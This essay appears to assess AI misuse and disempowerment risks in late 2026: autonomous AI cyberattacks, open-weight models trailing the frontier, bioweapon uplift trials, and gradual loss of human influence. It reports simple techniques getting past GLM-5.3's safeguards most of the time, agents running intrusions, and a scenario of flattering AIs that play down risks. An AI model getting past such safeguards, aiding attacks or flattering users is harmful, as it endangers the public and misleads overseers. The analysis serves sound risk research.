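In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't offer it to the public. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, so it first gave the model to organisations that defend important software, through Project Glasswing. Those organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws.

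Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means turning it into an attack. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. On that trend, AI would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November anyway. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

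The gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used other AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. So part of the ability that alarmed people in April was older and more widely available than the announcement suggested.

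### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026). The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026). Attackers were using software that lets an AI agent plan and carry out an intrusion, much of it written for authorised security tests. They paired this software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Such agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run.

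The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) followed on 5 December and describes campaigns since at least October against organisations worldwide, in several critical infrastructure sectors including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that an executive order tells the FBI to write "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, so the FBI's title doesn't mean that criminals have superhuman AI. Skinner adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

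Neither agency describes a new kind of attack. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools gave attackers only what a typical attacker could already get, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This fits an earlier NCSC forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 without creating new types. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) says that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and notes that the FBI gives no count of incidents.

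Without a count, it is hard to tell how much extra harm AI has done. If criminals switched to AI from older tools, AI-assisted attacks would rise faster than attacks overall. Three weeks before the NCSC's post, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. That report and the NCSC's post are compatible if attackers were mostly using AI to look for forgotten keys and unprotected systems that already existed. There is good evidence that AI already causes some additional harm, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

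### If the frontier stalls

Most attackers don't use the best models, so their tools could keep improving even if the best models didn't. They can use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to download, run and modify. Developers can't take a network back after publishing it.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the open-weight model that changed the debate. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai, but a US government assessment also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

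How far such models trail the frontier depends on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the best open model's score on a general index and looks up when a public closed model first reached it. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) fits METR's time horizons instead. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses the cybersecurity index. If each lag stays the same, open models reach the December 2026 frontier on these dates:

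| Estimate | Lag | Frontier ability openly available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, general ability | 3 months | March 2027 |
| Mozilla, time horizon | 4.4 months | April 2027 |
| Barry, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | June or July 2027 |

The time given in the last row is the relevant one here, but it may already be too long. It is based on October scores, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model that Raschka ranks first, came out in November.

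A stall could also lengthen the lag, because developers behind the frontier learn from it. In October, Epoch AI gave the open model GLM-5.3 a cybersecurity score of 160, just below Mythos Preview's 165, while the best closed models scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The best closed score rose about 2 points a month from 157 in March. If open models improve at that pace, they will reach 171 in early April 2027, or in late September at half the pace. Only a stall that stopped all developers at once, such as one caused by a severe chip shortage, would leave attackers with roughly the capabilities they have now.

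Prices and tools also matter. Mozilla found that an open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a general index at 30% of the price. Better attack software can also get more out of the same model. ARTEX, the attack framework that most concerned the NCSC and the FBI, appeared in July, and attackers were abusing it within weeks. It was no longer on GitHub after 8 October, but ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 exposed ARTEX control pages up to late November, 90% of them first seen after 8 October. Some of the pages belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

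### Whether defenders catch up

A stall gives defenders time too. An AI of fixed ability can find only so many flaws in existing software, and each one fixed everywhere is gone for good. Repairs are already under way. The head of the NCSC said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. The agency's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026) tells organisations to expect patches that address decades of neglected problems.

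Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, went further in early October and argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have accelerated attacks without causing a step change. When he wrote, GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible damage. A burst of critical flaw disclosures followed, which people named Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. He now expects people to muddle through an expensive change in how they work with software.

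A toy model shows when the danger would peak. Suppose half of all potential attackers have the new ability after a months, and defenders fix half of the flaws it can find every d months. Then after t months

danger = (1 − 2^(−t/a)) · 2^(−t/d)

where 100% would mean that every attacker has the ability and nobody has fixed anything. The first factor rises as the ability spreads, and the second falls as the flaws disappear. With a at 6 months:

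| Time to fix half the flaws | Danger peaks after | Peak | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 15% | almost 0% |
| 12 months | 9.5 months | 38% | 12% |
| 24 months | 14 months | 53% | 35% |
| 12 months, but a fifth are never fixed | 12 months | 45% | 30% |

Misuse could peak and then fall if AI progress stalls, as the optimists argue, but how far it falls depends mostly on the slowest defenders. The last row is probably closest to reality, since many organisations run old systems that nobody updates.

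Publishing a fix carries its own risk, because attackers can study it to learn what was wrong while users stay exposed until the update reaches them. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per attack. Lambert replies that a working browser attack is only one step, because the attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious page. That is true, but $1,000 is a low price for a step that used to need an expert.

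Defenders also can't use agents as freely as attackers, because a defender's agent could shut down the business it protects, while an attacker loses little if an agent breaks something. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) accepts that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can, but says they can still do a lot with it. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technical chiefs, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defence isn't mature enough to rely on. The FBI recommends automating a narrower set of responses, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, and having people review them afterwards.

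The head start from a restricted release helps more when defenders can fix flaws quickly. If defenders get six months with a model before attackers have an equally capable one, and they fix half the remaining flaws every three months, they will have fixed 75% by the time the attackers catch up. If fixing half takes a year, they will have fixed only 29%.

### If progress continues

With continued growth, each new generation of models can find flaws that the previous one missed, so a new wave begins before the last has passed. For the second row of the table, if a batch of flaws as large as the first becomes findable every six months, the danger settles at about five times the peak of a single wave. If the batches come once a year, it settles at two and a half times that peak. Slower progress therefore lowers the danger here as well as postponing it.

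The batches may shrink over time, and growth in AI capabilities helps defenders protect new software. A company that checks its code with the best closed model before release is using a tool about half a year ahead of what most attackers have, so few of the flaws those attackers could find will remain. These checks don't protect software already in use.

The standard for good security practice also changes. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger controls than its earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, but the two newer models, with their cyber safeguards turned off for the test, succeeded in every run they completed. On the same day, 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a week after a post that stressed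 familiar weaknesses. The November post was about what attackers were doing with models they already had, while AISI's result is about what they may have by the middle of 2027.

### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology is thinner, and most of it comes from older models. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a small trial in which participants' plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model's help as with the internet alone. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about its ChatGPT agent two months later. Neither company claimed to have shown that a novice could succeed with a model's help.

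Laboratory work is a harder test than writing a plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, but the difference was not significant. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. The pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold benefit, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI hindering novices slightly or helping them a lot.

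The mid-2025 models in that trial gave novices, at most, modest help in the laboratory. The trial can't establish how much today's models would help, so if progress stopped now, the first priority would be to repeat it with them. A stall would also help defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. A software fix can reach millions of machines in days, but a vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute, and nobody can immunize people in advance against every possible threat.

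### From harm to catastrophe

To cause a catastrophe, a cyberattack would have to disable essential services across a large area for longer than people could cope, so an increase in ordinary break-ins would not be enough. The attacker would probably have to get into many specialised systems at once and block repairs, and would also have to want that outcome, whereas most criminals want money. The claim that present AI makes such an attack possible therefore needs a separate threshold, well above the one for ordinary crime.

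Official warnings don't establish that AI can already enable severe attacks. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in the UK within two years, but an attack on infrastructure can be anything from a stolen database to a long power cut. The FBI's definition of critical infrastructure is also broad, and includes government offices.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but only weak reassurance about rare disasters. GLM-5.3 had been public for roughly three months by December. If models at its level caused a catastrophe once a month on average, the chance of none in that time would be 5%. If they caused one a year, it would be 78%.

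They also test only a score of about 160. If the threshold for catastrophe is above 171, today's best models fall short of it, and a permanent stall would keep it out of reach. If the threshold is between 160 and 171, a stall at the frontier wouldn't prevent the danger. Open models would then cross the threshold by July 2027 at the latest, assuming Barry's lag, and the danger would peak in the spring of 2028, assuming the toy model's one-year repair time.

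## Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control without any AI trying to escape or seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. If AI takes over human work and judgment step by step, they will need people less, and people will lose influence over them. This could happen without a sudden jump in capabilities and even if each AI does what its owner asks.

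### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also just by being useful to them. A government that ruins its population collects less tax and recruits worse soldiers, whether or not it holds elections. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more and is easy to overlook because no society has ever lacked it.

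In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they are paid to work. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and workers could no longer gain leverage by striking. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to faster competitors that didn't. In the milder scenario, people stay rich but control a falling share of the economy. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

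States depend on people for taxes, administration and force. Rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue, tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. A state funded by the profits of AI companies could become less responsive for the same reason. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to the population they come from. Automated forces might remove that limit, and better surveillance could let governments stop protests before they grow.

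In the argument about culture, ideas spread from person to person. An ideology that destroys its followers usually disappears with them, which limits the harm it can do. That limit weakens once AI can write, recommend and pass on ideas. Kulveit and colleagues give a mostly harmless early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, the posts ended up in training data, and other companies' models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

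Companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, which could make it harder for even a healthy state to correct the economy, or for voters to correct the state. Some remedies also shift the problem from the economy to the state. If the government pays everyone an income from AI profits, people can live without wages, but they then rely on the government for income when it no longer depends on them.

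### The hidden threshold

None of this requires a particular progress curve, but it does require AI to be cheaper and better than people across enough of the roles that give people leverage. The loss of leverage depends on which roles AI takes over. Governments would still need soldiers and taxpayers if AI did all translation and accounting, but people could lose much of their leverage if it replaced soldiers, police and the highest-paid workers, even if most people still had jobs.

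Nobody knows where this threshold is, and Kulveit and colleagues list it as an open research question. Dependence on AI alone would not make the loss permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people must lose both meaningful influence and every realistic way of regaining it.

Exponential, superexponential and slow piecewise progress would all eventually reach the capability threshold that the argument depends on. The argument fails if progress levels off permanently below that threshold. A temporary stall in capabilities has less effect than one might expect, because people's use of AI follows a different curve and can keep growing during the stall.

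### Capability and adoption

Adoption of a new technology usually follows an S-curve of its own. A few people try it, then it spreads quickly, and the last holdouts take years. Suppose AI stops improving when it can do 40% of all tasks, and adoption rises from 10% to 90% of those tasks over fifteen years. After t years, AI's share of all tasks is

share = 40% / (1 + 9 · 81^(−t/15))

| Years after AI stops improving | Adoption, as a share of tasks AI can do | AI's share of all tasks |
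| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 4% |
| 5 | 32% | 13% |
| 7.5 | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 68% | 27% |
| 15 | 90% | 36% |

AI's share of the work grows ninefold after its abilities stop improving. The share grows fastest seven and a half years into the stall, at almost three percentage points a year, compared with one point a year at the start. If people lose crucial leverage when AI does 30% of tasks, that happens after about 11 years, but it never happens if the threshold is 50%.

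Now suppose the stall ends and AI can suddenly do everything. The curve above follows a simple rule, in which K is the share of tasks AI can do:

growth rate of AI's share = 29% a year · (1 − share/K)

If the same rule continues with K at 100%, AI reaches half of all tasks on these dates:

| Length of the stall at 40% | AI does half of all tasks after |
| --- | --- |
| No stall | 10.8 years |
| 5 years | 11.5 years |
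| 10 years | 13.4 years |
| 15 years | 17.0 years |
| Permanent | never |

A ten-year stall delays the halfway point by only two and a half years, because adoption continues during the stall. Halving the speed of adoption, with no stall, delays it by almost 11 years. The rule favours fast adoption, since it assumes that organisations used to AI will quickly hand over new kinds of work. If the other 60% of tasks started their own fifteen-year rise in adoption from 10%, the ten-year stall would delay the halfway point by more than six years.

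People can also lose leverage before AI is adopted, because AI's capabilities, or just the expectation of them, can weaken their position directly. A strike loses force as soon as the employer could replace the strikers with AI, even if it never does. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies and students may stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect its largest effects to take decades. Researchers have to invent a method, then companies have to turn it into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control throughout, with more and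 more jobs consisting of directing and checking AI.

Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* use radiology as a case study. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan doubts that this is because radiologists are better than AI at some identifiable skill, and a job may involve more than the tasks listed in it.

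This view hardly depends on the capability curve either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their position. Narayanan (2026) makes one important exception in *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he says the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones.

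Slow adoption alone doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because the scenario they describe is also slow. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection, that a gradual arrival doesn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies. The disagreement is about whether people stay necessary. If organisations need people to direct and check AI, people keep their influence however much of the work AI does. Kulveit and colleagues think AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee, and that organisations that insist on trying will lose out to competitors. Radiology supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it is a heavily regulated field in which mistakes have serious consequences, so it is weaker evidence about industries where a company can drop human review and keep the savings.

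Time helps only if people use it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they say that institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. In the worked example, people still do 87% of tasks after five years. That puts them in a good position to demand new rules on taxes, ownership or automated policing, and a better one than they will be in ten years later.

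### Who would end up with the power

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages could disappear but argues that the profits would go to people rather than AIs, because people own the companies and the computers. Even if AIs earned wages, governments could tax them. People with money would also decide which films and news were worth making. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments that matter most. If their AI advisers were truthful, these people would learn that they were losing control and could agree to stop it.

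On this view, the likely result is a small elite with enormous power, unless the AI is misaligned. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would be disempowered, but people outside the elite would lose their influence either way.

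Ownership may also protect people less than the essay assumes. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights and taxes both need a state to enforce them, so people who rely on them depend more on the state just as it needs citizens less. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that formal authority can outlast real influence. The British monarch, for example, still signs every law. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of influence.

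The essay also suggests dealing with the problem as it appears, since a slow change gives people time to understand it and AI could help them respond. That is reasonable while people still have the power to act on what they learn. The essay then describes a version of the scenario that its author found more convincing than expected, in which people prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant risks. Those who distrust such systems use AI less, earn less from it and own a shrinking share of the economy, so the people most worried about the trend have the least power to change it.

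Jedlička (2026) thinks Kulveit and colleagues treat society as too passive (*Why do we need social singularity?*). The feedback loops they describe all make things worse, although people usually resist when a technology threatens them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters negotiated limits on AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Countries also differ in their laws and politics, so human influence is unlikely to decline uniformly worldwide.

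Resistance makes the outcome harder to predict, but it doesn't guarantee a good one. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as Jedlička acknowledges. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. Resistance is most likely to succeed early on, while employers and governments still need the protesters.

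### What jobs and adoption figures can show

The evidence on adoption in 2026 is mixed, with the fastest change inside the AI companies. In Chan and colleagues' figures for Anthropic, the share of research work that AI did with light supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. If adoption in the worked example followed the same S-curve, going from 10% to 90% would take about six months instead of fifteen years. However, part of the rise came from better models, and few organisations are as eager or as well equipped to use AI as the ones that build it.

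Even in AI research, being able to do a high share of the tasks isn't the same as being able to do the whole job. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) relays an argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities that AI may speed up its own improvement without speeding up its adoption, because people and institutions are slow to change. AI research is an exception because the developers are also the users.

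Older figures from outside the industry show how much access to AI can exceed its use. According to Narayanan's slides, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In 2025, almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures suggest that AI use was spreading slowly at the time, but they are too old to show whether the much more capable agents of 2026 are spreading at the same pace.

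Employment is an even less direct measure of influence. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. Both sides therefore expect strong wages and plentiful jobs for now. Job losses wouldn't settle the matter either, because people who leave a shrinking profession can find other work and still vote. People can also lose influence while keeping their jobs, if AI makes the decisions they used to make.

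Counting users has a similar weakness, because it doesn't distinguish a doctor who checks a diagnosis with a chatbot from one who copies its answer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, argues that deferring to AI is disempowering only when it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that aren't really their own.

Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much money AI spends without supervision, and whether elections still change what governments do. If elections kept their effect while AI's share of work rose from 4% to 36%, that would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If elections lost their effect early in that rise, the threshold would be lower than 40% of tasks, and a stall at 40% would come too late.
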